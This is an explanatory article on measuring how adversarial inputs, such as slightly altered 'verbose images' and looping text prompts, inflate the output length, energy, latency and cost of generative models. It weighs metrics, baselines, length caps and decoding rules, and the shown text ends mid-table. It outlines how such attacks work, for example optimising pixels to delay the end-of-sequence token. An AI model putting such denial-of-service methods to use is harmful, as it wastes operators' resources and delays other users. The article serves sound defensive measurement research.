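# Measuring how much adversarial inputs inflate the energy use and latency of generative models

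## How longer outputs cost time and energy, and what a multiplier claims

A generative language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token takes computing time and electricity. An output-inflating input makes the model write a far longer answer than an ordinary input of the same kind would. The sender wants to keep the model running, which delays the answer and uses energy on the graphics processor (GPU), and hardly cares what the answer contains. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, class these inputs as attacks on availability, meaning that they make a service slow or expensive but may leave its answers correct. Other authors use the terms energy-latency attacks or sponge attacks.

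Altered images are the main case. A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. Someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the model, when asked for a caption, writes a long, rambling answer where a sentence would do. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported that, on one image collection, altered images produced outputs 7.87 times as long as the originals did. Text prompts, retrieved documents and sound recordings can have the same effect on models that accept them.

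Researchers usually state the damage as a multiplier. Its meaning depends on how a model uses time and energy to process a request.

### From the request to the last token

*ChronoPatch* (2026), a paper on attacks of this kind, describes the typical vision-language model as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, an alignment module converts those into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The language model processes the image as a series of input tokens, alongside the tokens of the written prompt.

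The language model then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and generates the first output token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units fully busy, while in decode the GPU spends most of its time loading the model's weights and stored data from memory.

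This makes output tokens take far longer to process than input tokens. In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026) timed Mistral-Small-2603, a Mistral language model, on two NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPUs handling one request at a time. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, their fitted coefficients imply roughly 0.01 milliseconds per input token and 4.3 milliseconds per output token.

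During decode, the model repeatedly reloads the KV cache, which stores the attention data (the "keys" and "values") of all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every input or output token. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that with long contexts it often takes up more GPU memory than the model itself. A long output therefore takes time and also occupies memory that other people's requests may need.

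Decode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches the length cap, the maximum number of output tokens that the operator allows for one request. An output-inflating input delays the end-of-sequence token for as long as possible. If it succeeds completely, the output runs to the length cap, so the token count, meaning the number of output tokens, equals a setting that the operator chose.

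### Watts and joules

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, in watts. Energy is the total it uses, in joules, and one joule is one watt for one second. A GPU that draws 300 watts for ten seconds uses 3,000 joules. The distinction matters for inputs that inflate output, because power can fall while energy rises, or the reverse.

Longer outputs can lower a GPU's average power draw while increasing the total energy it uses. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured both effects on a single H200 GPU running Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, with prompts of 2,048 tokens. With four requests running together, the GPU drew about 559 watts when each request produced one output token, a workload that is nearly all prefill. The average fell to about 273 watts when each produced 128 tokens. In a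 run with sixteen requests together, increasing the output from one token each to 512 raised total energy from 1,028 to 11,455 joules. An operator who monitored only power draw could therefore mistake a successful attack for a period of low demand.

Longer outputs use more energy partly because a GPU draws some power whenever it is on. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates this static power from dynamic power, which varies with the GPU's activity. A long decode phase with low GPU activity still draws static power throughout. In the tests reported in *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), the GPU used by far the most energy in every stage, and the processor and main memory added little.

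### A fixed cost and a cost per token

A simple model covers most of what follows from the two phases:

cost = F + c × N

N is the number of output tokens. F is the fixed time or energy each request uses, whatever the length of the answer, to prepare the image, run the vision encoder, do prefill, and complete some set-up. Each output token adds c. The formula works for both time in seconds and energy in joules, with different values of F and c for each.

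An altered image normally has the same dimensions as its original and comes with the same prompt, so F is about the same for both. In the invented example below, each output token uses 2 joules.

| F (joules) | Ordinary token count | Adversarial token count | Token multiplier | Energy of each (joules) | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 400 | 8 | 100 and 800 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 400 | 8 | 120 and 820 | 6.8 |
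| 200 | 50 | 400 | 8 | 300 and 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 200 | 1,600 | 8 | 600 and 3,400 | 5.7 |

Every row has eight times the tokens, and only the first has eight times the energy. The fixed cost sits in both the numerator and the denominator and pulls the ratio towards 1. A little algebra gives the general rule. Let A be the token multiplier, and let f be the share of the ordinary request's cost that comes from its output tokens, so that f = cN / (F + cN) with N the ordinary token count. Then

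cost multiplier = 1 + f × (A − 1)

In the third row, f is one third, so 1 + 7/3 gives the 3.3. Gu and colleagues use the same formula for any chain of processing steps in which an attack slows only one step. As long as c stays constant and F is above zero, a longer output multiplies time or energy by less than it multiplies the number of tokens. The gap is widest where ordinary answers are short, as captions are. Images also add to F. Chung and colleagues point out that the encoder requires extra computation and that preparing an image on the main processor can delay the GPU.

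Gao and colleagues found that both delay and energy rose roughly linearly with output length in the vision-language models they tested. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) gives a linear fit for text models, with energy in joules equal to 1.72 × N − 6.48, that accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Fixed energy use cannot be negative, so the −6.48 is best read as an artifact of the fit, in a setting where prefill used almost no energy.

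In other settings, prefill takes a significant share of the energy. In the experiments of *Towards Green AI* (2026), decode took most of the energy in four of five scenarios, and the exception had an input much longer than its output. Vellaisamy and colleagues give a clearer example with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, using batches of sixteen requests and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When they increased the output about 51-fold, from 10 to 512 tokens, the energy rose only about fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Energy per token, which is the energy of the requests divided by their output tokens, fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, so that figure alone would make the longer outputs look like a tenfold improvement even though they used more energy in total.

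Krupp and colleagues' results can be used to compare multipliers in tokens, time and energy. Their fitted formula has terms for the prompt length, its square, the output length, and the product of prompt and output length. For a fixed prompt, it reduces to F + c × N. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, their coefficients give 2.6 seconds and about 1,610 joules for 500 output tokens, and 9.0 seconds and about 5,140 joules for 2,000. Generating four times the tokens therefore takes 3.5 times as long and uses 3.2 times the energy. With a prompt of 200,000 tokens, much more than a single picture would normally need, the same fourfold increase takes only 1.9 times as long and uses 1.6 times the energy.

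All of this assumes a constant c, which fails for very long outputs, where later tokens take more time and energy. The value of c also depends on how many requests share the GPU, because with more requests each token usually takes longer but uses less energy.

### What "8 times" leaves open

The inflation multiplier is the amount a model uses on an adversarial input divided by the amount it uses on a baseline input, an ordinary input chosen for comparison. Both amounts are measured in the same stated unit (tokens, seconds or joules). Gu and colleagues call this quantity the "amplification factor". For an altered image, they divide by the amount used on the clean original. When an adversarial input has no original, they divide by the median amount used on a set of ordinary inputs, chosen in advance and run with the same model, settings and hardware.

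Some papers give percentage increases, which need converting to multipliers. According to the survey, the VLMInferSlow attack lengthened outputs by up to 128%, a multiplier of about 2.3.

A ratio also doesn't show absolute size. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on image classifiers that raised the delay to about 11 milliseconds on two image collections. That was 22 times the ordinary delay on one collection and 1.5 times on the other, because the ordinary delays were different.

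They conclude that results in this field are often not comparable. A multiplier such as "8 times", reported alone, leaves out seven facts needed to compare it with other results. Anyone who runs the measurement has to settle these facts in roughly the order below, because the unit determines the instrument, and the baseline and the cap must not change once the runs have begun.

1. The unit. One pair of inputs gave 4, 3.5 and 3.2 in the example above. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), another paper on altered images, reports tokens, joules and seconds but treats the token count as the main measure, on the reasoning that a longer output directly means more energy and delay. The direction is right. The proportion need not be.

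2. The baseline. Gu and colleagues discuss ReasoningBomb, a set of prompts that provoke very long chains of reasoning, with a reported ratio of 286.7. That figure divides the length of the output by the length of the attacker's own prompt. Against ordinary queries the same attack produced six to seven times as many tokens.

3. The length cap. For an input that always runs to the cap, the token multiplier is simply the cap divided by the baseline's token count. Take a baseline answer of 64 tokens (an invented figure again): a cap of 512 gives 8 and a cap of 1,024 gives 16, with the same image and the same model. Gu and colleagues accordingly call the factor in such cases a deployment parameter rather than a property of the attack.

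4. The load on the machine. GPUs usually process many requests together, in batches, and Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. The c of a lone request on an empty GPU is therefore a poor guide to the c of a busy service.

5. The hardware. A GPU that halved F and c alike would leave the multiplier where it was. Real differences are seldom so even. Decode depends mostly on memory speed and prefill on arithmetic, so a GPU with faster memory and no faster arithmetic should lower c more than F, and the multiplier with it.

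6. The way of averaging. Two images with multipliers of 15 and 1 average to 8, although one of them did nothing at all. "Up to 8 times" describes the single worst case.

7. Who bears the cost. The operator pays for the electricity, but the delay may fall on the attacker. Much serving software now uses continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave the running group at every generation step, so a short request need not wait for a long one to finish. Under that arrangement Wang and colleagues found that long outputs mostly slowed the attacker's own requests. Co-located users, whose ordinary requests ran on the same GPU, often waited hardly any longer for their first token, even when malicious requests made up a large part of the traffic. Their position worsens once the KV caches of the long requests fill the GPU's memory, because the software must then hold new requests back or evict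 running ones.

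## Choosing a metric that matches the harm and the access available

A long output can use a lot of an operator's electricity without other users noticing. Choosing a metric therefore starts with identifying who bears the loss. The available access then determines whether anyone can measure that loss or only a proxy for it.

### Who is harmed, and what shows it

An operator concerned about electricity use needs to measure energy per request, in joules. Energy per token is misleading here because it can fall while the request's total energy rises. Vellaisamy and colleagues trace the confusion to billing, because providers charge by the token but a GPU uses energy for as long as it is allocated to a batch of requests.

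The operator may care more about lost capacity. A direct measure is the number of ordinary requests the system completes per minute within its latency targets. Total output tokens per second is unsuitable because it includes the useless tokens generated in response to adversarial inputs.

Long requests also reduce capacity by holding KV cache memory. With a prompt of P tokens and an output of N, the cache holds P + 1 tokens after the first step, P + 2 after the second, and so on. If every step takes t seconds, the request's total occupancy in token-seconds is

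occupancy = t × (P × N + N × (N + 1) / 2)

The last term grows with the square of the output length. Increasing the output from 50 to 400 tokens multiplies occupancy by about 9 with a 1,000-token prompt and by about 19 with a 100-token prompt. This is one of the few cases in which the damage can exceed the token multiplier.

End-to-end latency measures how much time the person who sent the request loses. That person is often the attacker, in which case this delay harms nobody else. It becomes a harm when someone sends the adversarial input unknowingly, for instance by uploading an altered picture found on a web page. Time to first token (TTFT) doesn't capture this delay, because the first token normally arrives before the output has grown long.

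Harm to co-located users has to be measured from their own requests. The attacker's token count and end-to-end latency don't measure this harm, and Wang and colleagues found that they can be almost completely unrelated to it. Time to first token (TTFT) is the best starting point, because a user whose request can't join the running batch waits before seeing any output.

Monetary cost is the metric needed by whoever pays for the tokens. A shop that runs a public chatbot on another company's model pays for every token generated in response to a visitor's picture, regardless of how much electricity the model uses. An attacker with a paid account also pays for the long output, and Wang and colleagues reason that such an attack is worthwhile only if the damage to the provider exceeds the attacker's bill. Response time is a poor measure of this harm because, under per-token pricing, a slow answer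 costs the same as a fast one of the same length.

### The metrics defined

| Metric | Definition | Harm it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTFT | Time from sending a request to receiving its first output token; on the server, queueing plus prefill | Co-located users waiting to start | Extra output length |
| Time per output token (TPOT) | Average time between output tokens once generation has begun | Slower generation on a crowded GPU | Extra output length |
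| Inter-token latency | Each single gap between one output token and the next | Stalls in the middle of an answer | The total wait |
| End-to-end latency | Time from sending a request to receiving its last token | Delay to the sender of that request | Delay to anyone else |
| Tail percentile (P95, P99) | The value that 95% or 99% of requests do not exceed | Severe delay to a few users | The typical wait |
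| Energy per request | Joules spent on one whole request | The operator's electricity use | Delay, or memory held |
| Energy per token | Energy per request divided by its output tokens | Efficiency of hardware and software | The energy that extra length adds |
| Monetary cost | Input tokens × their price, plus output tokens × their price | The customer's bill | The provider's electricity use |

Three of the delay metrics fit together. For an output of N tokens,

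end-to-end latency = TTFT + (N − 1) × TPOT

An output-inflating input works mainly by raising N, the number of output tokens. On a GPU with spare capacity, time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT) barely change, so an experimenter who reports only those two could miss the attack.

TPOT is the average gap between tokens in an answer, while inter-token latency is measured for each gap. Suppose an answer of 101 tokens arrives at a steady 20 milliseconds per token, except for one 3-second pause when the serving software evicts the request and later resumes it. TPOT comes to about 50 milliseconds, which looks like a mildly slow service, whereas the individual inter-token latencies show the pause.

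Percentiles across users matter for the same reason. Suppose that out of 1,000 ordinary requests, 980 wait 0.2 seconds for their first token and 20 wait 30 seconds because an attack has briefly filled the memory. The median is still 0.2 seconds and the mean is only 0.8, but P99 is 30. *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) requires at least 1,000 samples for P99 and 10,000 for P99.9, so a test with 50 altered images can't support any statement about P99. The document is one researcher's expired draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has no standing as a standard. Its definitions are still useful because they settle details that published measurements tend to leave unspecified.

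### Three positions of access

Someone who runs an open model on their own GPU can record nearly everything in the table. They know the exact token counts, can time each token, and can read the GPU's energy use through NVML. They can also repeat a run under identical settings, which the other two positions don't readily allow. Vellaisamy and colleagues disabled the end-of-sequence token so that each request produced exactly the number of tokens they chose. This works well for measuring energy and time per token, but it can't be used to test an attack that works by changing when the end-of-sequence token appears.

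On a private GPU, the experimenter simulates any co-located users and chooses how many requests share the GPU. The measured energy use is real, but it is specific to that load.

The operator of a live service has the real load and the server's records of queueing, batch size, cache use and preemptions. With these, the operator can split TTFT into queueing time and prefill time, which distinguishes delay caused by a crowded system from delay caused by a long prompt. Energy is harder to measure for the operator than for the lone experimenter, because one GPU reading covers many requests at once. Dividing a batch's energy equally among its requests assigns a short request some of the energy used by a long one. A cleaner method is to replay the same ordinary traffic with and without the adversarial requests and attribute the difference in energy to those requests.

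The operator must also decide where the measured system ends. Gaikwad distinguishes the model engine, which runs the model and schedules requests, from the application gateway around it, which adds login checks, rate limits and safety filters. Measurements at the engine suit comparisons of serving software, while measurements at the gateway are closer to what a customer experiences. The gateway adds its own delay to both the adversarial input and the ordinary one, so the multiplier can differ between the two boundaries.

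An outside customer using the model through an API can see the reported token usage, the price, when each piece of the answer arrives, and any refusal or error. They cannot see the batch size, the hardware, its power draw, or the amount of other traffic. They also cannot tell how much of the wait before the first piece of the answer is queueing and how much is prefill.

Services that stream their answers may send several tokens in one chunk, in which case the time between chunks is not the inter-token latency. Gaikwad suggests reporting the time between chunks under its own name unless the server timestamps each token. The customer's timings also include network delay, so it should be measured separately.

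Some services hide the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Counting the visible words then misses most of an attack that inflates the reasoning, so the customer should use the reported token usage and check that it includes the hidden tokens. If the first visible token comes only after the reasoning ends, such an attack also increases the time to first token (TTFT) that the customer measures, but not the time the server takes to generate its first token.

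These limits explain why attack researchers favour token counts for hosted models. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested prompts on the commercial models DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used output length as their main metric because it correlates strongly with energy use and latency. This is a sensible choice for a customer who claims only an increase in tokens.

### Estimating a hosted model's energy from outside

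Energy-tracking software such as CodeCarbon needs access to the hardware, as *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) notes, so API customers can't use it to measure a model's energy use directly. Researchers have instead estimated energy use from response times and assumptions about the hardware.

The estimates by Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, cover 30 models and rest on a formula that comes to

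energy = (TTFT + N / generation speed) × assumed power × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and similar overheads. Jegham and colleagues took the times from public tests of commercial APIs but based the power on several assumptions. They assigned each model a number of GPUs by its size, treated undisclosed flagship models as large ones on eight GPUs, and assumed that eight requests shared the hardware. They estimated 0.42 watt-hours (Wh, each equal to 3,600 joules) for a short query to GPT-4o and more than 33 Wh for a long prompt to o3 or DeepSeek-R1.

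If the response time and the machine's power stay fixed, the energy estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, which is the number of requests that share the machine. Jegham and colleagues considered batch sizes of 4 to 16 realistic, so the same observed response time can give energy estimates that differ by a factor of four.

Measurements on a local copy of the model can replace some of the guesswork. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) ran two Mistral models on six types of NVIDIA GPU and sent the same 100 prompts to Mistral's API. The API finished the smaller model's set in 718 seconds, compared with 1,559 on the fastest local GPU, but it produced only about 111,000 tokens to the local run's 328,000 or so, so it was slower per token. They then matched the API to the H100-PCI, a version of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU, by time per token. They estimated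 that the API run used about 101 Wh based on the energy per token measured locally, or about 62 Wh if the GPU drew 90% of its rated power. Both estimates used the same run and GPU, so the 1.6-fold difference came from the power assumption alone.

Response time is also an unreliable guide to the hardware used. A provider can spread a model over several GPUs, which shortens the response but raises the power draw, so a faster answer may have used more energy. Krupp and colleagues acknowledge this but consider time per token a reasonable proxy for energy use when a model fits on a single GPU. That seems fair for rough estimates of ordinary use, but the proxy is too imprecise for comparisons where a factor of two matters.

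*The Real Cost of Context*, a later study by the same group, widened the search to 15 local set-ups. Krupp and colleagues fitted a formula for response time to each set-up and to Mistral's API, chose the set-up whose predictions were closest to the API's, and used its measured energy as the estimate for the API. They chose two H200 GPUs handling one request at a time. Their test prompts ran from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, with outputs of at most 2,000, so the match depended heavily on prefill. The match is poor for output generation, the stage that an output-inflating input lengthens. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an output of 2,000, the fitted formulas give 14.0 seconds for the API and 9.0 for the chosen set-up. Krupp and colleagues describe the result as an estimate under the local machine's power characteristics, and they measured only the GPUs' energy.

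None of these methods produces an independent energy multiplier. Jegham and colleagues' formula assumes the same power, batch size and PUE for the adversarial and baseline inputs, so these values cancel and the multiplier is just the ratio of the two response times. In the local-equivalent method, once the customer has entered the token counts, the multiplier comes entirely from the local machine.

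A third method multiplies the number of output tokens by a fixed energy per token, so its energy multiplier equals the token multiplier. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) assumed about 2 Wh per thousand output tokens for cloud models. It therefore listed the same 1.6 Wh per query for three of them, although their average response times were 17, 42 and 51 seconds. Multiplying response time by the same power for all three would have given the slowest model three times the energy of the fastest.

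Comparing estimates with measurements gives some idea of how far off the estimates can be. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a Microsoft study, estimated energy per query from assumptions about hardware and use, then compared the results with measurements from an open benchmark. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes long outputs, the median estimate was 10.6 Wh, with the middle half of the estimates between 4.29 and 21.7 Wh. The benchmark's median was 20.9 Wh. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate was too high, at 0.09 Wh compared with 0.04 Wh measured. These estimates were off by about a factor of two even though both models are open and their designs are public, so an outsider estimating a closed model's energy use probably can't expect a smaller error.

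### What the providers have disclosed

Few companies publish per-prompt figures. In compiling *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published energy estimates, Bahi (2026) found such figures from only Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI among the sources reviewed. Mistral AI's figures cover emissions and water use but not energy per response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh in a June 2025 blog post, and Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps.

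The two numbers are close but not directly comparable, because one is an average and the other a median, and only Google explained what it had counted. Its paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), objects that OpenAI's figure can't be compared with any other because it was published without a method or measurement boundary. Google's own figure depends heavily on the boundary. Counting only the active AI processors, on well-used machines in its more efficient data centres, gave 0.10 Wh for the same kind of prompt. The 0.24 Wh figure also includes the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the data centre's overhead.

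Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, list a third figure, a median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft Research. Bahi classifies the work behind it as modelling, so the figure was not measured on a live service.

For a short chat answer, Bahi adjusted 33 energy estimates to a common boundary. They ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100, but the five for the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a generic large-scale service, were within a factor of 1.8 of one another. The evidence is much weaker for long outputs, which are the ones that matter for an inflation attack. Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range from 1.1 to 34. Nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues, so any error in that study's assumptions about batch size and hardware carries over into the reference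 value.

Multiplying a disclosed energy figure by an attack's token multiplier, such as 0.24 Wh by 8 to get 1.9 Wh, gives an unreliable estimate. The fixed part of the energy use doesn't grow with the output. The disclosed figure also describes a different prompt from the one under attack, and energy use varies by task. Bahi gives 0.071 Wh for captioning an image, about a fifth of the value for a short chat answer, though this comes from a single study that ran requests without batching. Disclosed figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy use of its median prompt fell 33-fold within a year.

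A typical figure is also least accurate for the requests that use the most energy. In Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the top 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity. An output-inflating input is designed to put a request into that group. A provider that estimates energy use by multiplying its prompt count by a median would see no change in its estimate during an attack.

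### One input measured eight ways

The earlier example from *The Real Cost of Context* extends to the other metrics. Its prompt has 10,000 tokens, and its output grows from 500 to 2,000. Suppose the prompt is a document in which someone has planted text, and the output is a model's summary of it. The bill uses invented prices, under which an output token costs four times as much as an input token, and the cache occupancy follows from the formula given earlier.

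| Metric | Ordinary | Adversarial | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| KV cache occupancy (token-seconds) | 22,000 | 94,500 | 4.3 |
| End-to-end latency | 2.6 s | 9.0 s | 3.5 |
| Energy per request | 1,610 J | 5,140 J | 3.2 |
| Bill (in input-token prices) | 12,000 | 18,000 | 1.5 |
| TTFT (approximate) | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 1.0 |
| TPOT | 4.3 ms | 4.3 ms | 1.0 |
| Energy per token | 3.2 J | 2.6 J | 0.8 |

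The customer pays only 50% more, because the long document accounts for most of the bill regardless of what the model writes. TTFT and TPOT stay normal, and energy per token falls by 20%.

The table has no data on co-located users because the machine served nobody else. On a shared machine, their TTFT would depend on how full the cache already was, which one could hardly infer from the attacker's own figures.

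### A rule for choosing

The primary metric should be the quantity the harmed party loses, measured on that party's own requests or equipment. If the harm is the operator's extra electricity use, the metric is energy per request. If it is lost capacity, the metric is the number of ordinary requests completed on time. For the person waiting, it is end-to-end latency, and for other users on the same hardware, it is the 99th-percentile time to first token (P99 TTFT) of their own requests. For whoever pays for the service, it is the bill.

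Studies should report two other metrics alongside the main one. The first is the output token count, which lets readers see whether a high multiplier comes from longer output or from something else, such as a queue. The second measures the effect on another party who might be harmed, such as ordinary users' time to first token (TTFT) when the main metric is the operator's energy use, so that readers don't mistake harm to one party for harm to all. Each metric should be given as absolute values for the adversarial and baseline inputs, with the multiplier calculated from them.

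Researchers who lack the access needed to measure the primary metric should limit their claims to what they measured. For example, an outside customer who records eight times as many output tokens can report that increase, the measured delay and the bill. They can also give an energy estimate as a range in watt-hours, with its assumptions stated, but should not present it as an energy multiplier.

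## Setting the baseline, the decoding rule and the length cap

After choosing a metric, an experimenter has to set the baseline input, the length cap, and the decoding rule, which determines how the model picks each token. Each setting can change the token multiplier severalfold even when the attack stays the same. The verbose-images experiment by Gao and colleagues illustrates this because they repeated part of it under several caps and decoding rules and published the resulting lengths.

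### The verbose-images experiment

Gao and colleagues tested four vision-language models, all since replaced by newer ones. BLIP has 224 million parameters, BLIP-2 contains a language model with 2.7 billion, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both contain Vicuna-7B, which has about 7 billion. They randomly picked 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet, and had every model describe them. BLIP and BLIP-2 received no written prompt, and the other two received the question "What is the content of this image?"

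They altered each photograph through 1,000 rounds of optimisation, using full access to the model. Each round changed the pixels slightly to make the end-of-sequence token less likely at every position, the model less certain of each token, and the tokens more varied. No pixel value could move by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, they tested the original photographs, the same photographs with random noise, and two older attacks, sponge samples and NICGSlowDown.

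All runs used a single NVIDIA A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, a length cap of 512 tokens, and nucleus sampling. This decoding rule is partly random, so each result is an average over three runs. BLIP-2 generated an average of 8.8 tokens for the original MS-COCO photographs and 226.7 for the altered ones, a multiplier of 25.7. The multiplier for InstructBLIP was only 2.2, partly because its ordinary answers were already 64 tokens long.

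Verbose images still lengthen outputs on later models. *Hidden Tail* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, reports that they produced outputs averaging 475 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL, 1,224 on MiMo-VL and 1,079 on Gemma3. The last two averages are more than double the 512-token cap that Gao and colleagues used, so *Hidden Tail* must have used a higher cap, and its output lengths can't be compared with theirs.

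### How the cap sets the multiplier

Gao and colleagues ran BLIP-2 under four caps. The lengths below are their averages for MS-COCO, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Length cap | Original photograph (tokens) | Altered photograph (tokens) | Token multiplier | Altered output as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 61.6 | 7.8 | 48% |
| 256 | 8.2 | 109.1 | 13.3 | 43% |
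| 512 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7 | 44% |
| 1,024 | 8.2 | 417.7 | 51.1 | 41% |

Each doubling of the cap roughly doubles the multiplier, because ordinary captions end after about eight tokens whatever the cap, while captions for the altered photographs fill a nearly constant share of it. "About 44% of the cap" summarizes this attack much better than "26 times", because it holds approximately for all four rows. The ImageNet results follow the same pattern, with multipliers from 7.8 to 52.8.

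The cap also affects how far apart two attacks appear. Raising it from 128 to 1,024 tokens made the outputs from verbose images 6.8 times as long, but those from sponge samples only 1.8 times as long. Verbose images therefore produced 3.7 times as many tokens as sponge samples at a cap of 128, and 13.6 times as many at 1,024. The attacks ranked in the same order at every cap, as Gao and colleagues concluded. However, a claim that one attack is "four times stronger" than another would hold only for one cap.

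More recent attacks come closer to the cap, so their multipliers depend on it even more. *LingoLoop Attack* describes images that trap a model in repetition and, according to its abstract, consistently drive it to the generation limit. The abstract also reports that with relaxed limits, outputs reach up to 367 times the ordinary token count. BenchOverflow, a later paper on long outputs, cites a figure of up to 30 times for the same attack. Both figures are maxima and may come from different images, but the longer permitted output is the obvious reason for the twelvefold gap.

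The length cap also distorts comparisons of text attacks across models. Li and colleagues capped output at 1,024 tokens for six of their twelve open models and at between 2,048 and 8,192 for the other six. On Llama3-1B, their repetition attack succeeded on every input and produced the full 1,024 tokens on average, against 294 for ordinary prompts, a multiplier of 3.5. On Llama2-13B, with a cap of 8,192, it succeeded on 91% of inputs and the multiplier was 25. The attack was slightly less reliable on Llama2-13B, but comparing only the multipliers would make that model look about seven times as vulnerable.

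Varying the cap is most informative when the images stay the same. In *ChronoPatch*, the search for an effective patch stops as soon as one candidate reaches the cap, which was 512 tokens for one model and 1,024 for the others. The next stage makes the patch less visible and accepts any output longer than a threshold based on the length of the ordinary answer. The procedure does not select for outputs that would continue past 1,024 tokens. Running the finished images under a higher cap would show whether the outputs do continue, whereas optimising new images for each cap would test a different attack each time.

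### Outputs that the cap cuts off

When the cap stops an output, the experimenter learns only that the full output would have been at least as long as the cap. Statisticians call such data censored. Survival times in a medical trial are censored in the same way when the trial ends while some patients are still alive.

Counting each output that reaches the cap as 512 tokens makes the average a lower bound on the average length without the cap. An output stuck in a loop may never end, in which case no uncapped average exists.

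Censoring also makes averages ambiguous. Suppose the outputs for 1,000 altered photographs average 227 tokens under a cap of 512. Every output may have ended on its own near 227 tokens, or 43% may have hit the cap while the rest remained ordinary eight-token captions. Doubling the cap would leave the average at 227 in the first case and raise it to about 449 in the second. BLIP-2's actual average under the doubled cap was 418, so the second explanation is much closer. It also fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that output lengths formed a long cluster and a short one. Some altered photographs failed to lengthen the output, and others led InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 to apologise that it could not describe the image.

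Their tables give average lengths but not the share of outputs that hit the cap. Anyone who has averages for two caps can estimate it:

average share still running between the caps = (average length under the higher cap − average length under the lower cap) / (higher cap − lower cap)

For caps of 512 and 1,024 tokens, this gives (417.7 − 226.7) / 512, or about 37%. The share of outputs still running can only fall as length increases, so at least 37% must have reached 512 tokens, assuming the same images and decoding rule under both caps. That assumption may not hold exactly, because the formula gives 37% between 128 and 256 tokens but 46% between 256 and 512. The rise could come from sampling noise or from optimising new images for each cap. Either way, the estimate is rough, and a direct count would have been easy to publish.

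*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) caps outputs at 5,000 tokens and reports the shares that exceed 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens (cap-saturation rates), along with the full distribution of lengths. Because every run has the same cap, the distribution is complete up to 5,000 tokens, and readers can work out the effect of a lower cap. If fewer than half of the outputs reach the cap, it does not change the median length. If more than half do, the median equals the cap and shows only that most outputs were cut off.

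Published "attack success rates" often look like the share of runs that reach the cap, but they may measure something else. *ChronoPatch* counts an altered image as successful only if its output reaches the cap. Li and colleagues ran each input 16 times and counted it as successful if more than 12.5% of the runs, meaning at least three, reached the cap. A 90% success rate under that rule could mean that far fewer than 90% of runs reached the cap, although the average lengths in their best cases suggest that the share was near 90%. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) argues for comparing attacks by common measures of when generation stops. The simplest of these is the share of individual runs that reach a stated length.

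The cap can censor the baseline too. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had models continue a text instead of answering a question. GLM4-9B's outputs on ordinary inputs averaged 624 tokens, and 54% of them hit the cap of 1,024. Under attack, every output hit the cap, for a multiplier of 1.6. In the question-answering test, with ordinary answers of 188 tokens and a cap of 4,096, the same attack on the same model had a multiplier of about 20. The 1.6 is low mostly because the cap left little room above the baseline. When the cap cuts off both ordinary and adversarial outputs, the measured ratio isn't even a reliable lower bound, because the ordinary outputs might have grown as much as the adversarial ones under a higher cap.

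### How the decoding rule changes the length

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoding rule uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy search takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial answers at once, five in this experiment, and returns the one with the best overall score. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

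Gao and colleagues tried all four on BLIP-2 with the cap at 512, using k = 10 and a nucleus total of 0.9. These are the results for MS-COCO.

| Decoding rule | Original photograph (tokens) | Altered photograph (tokens) | Token multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 8.2 | 324.0 | 39.6 |
| Beam search | 9.5 | 437.0 | 45.9 |
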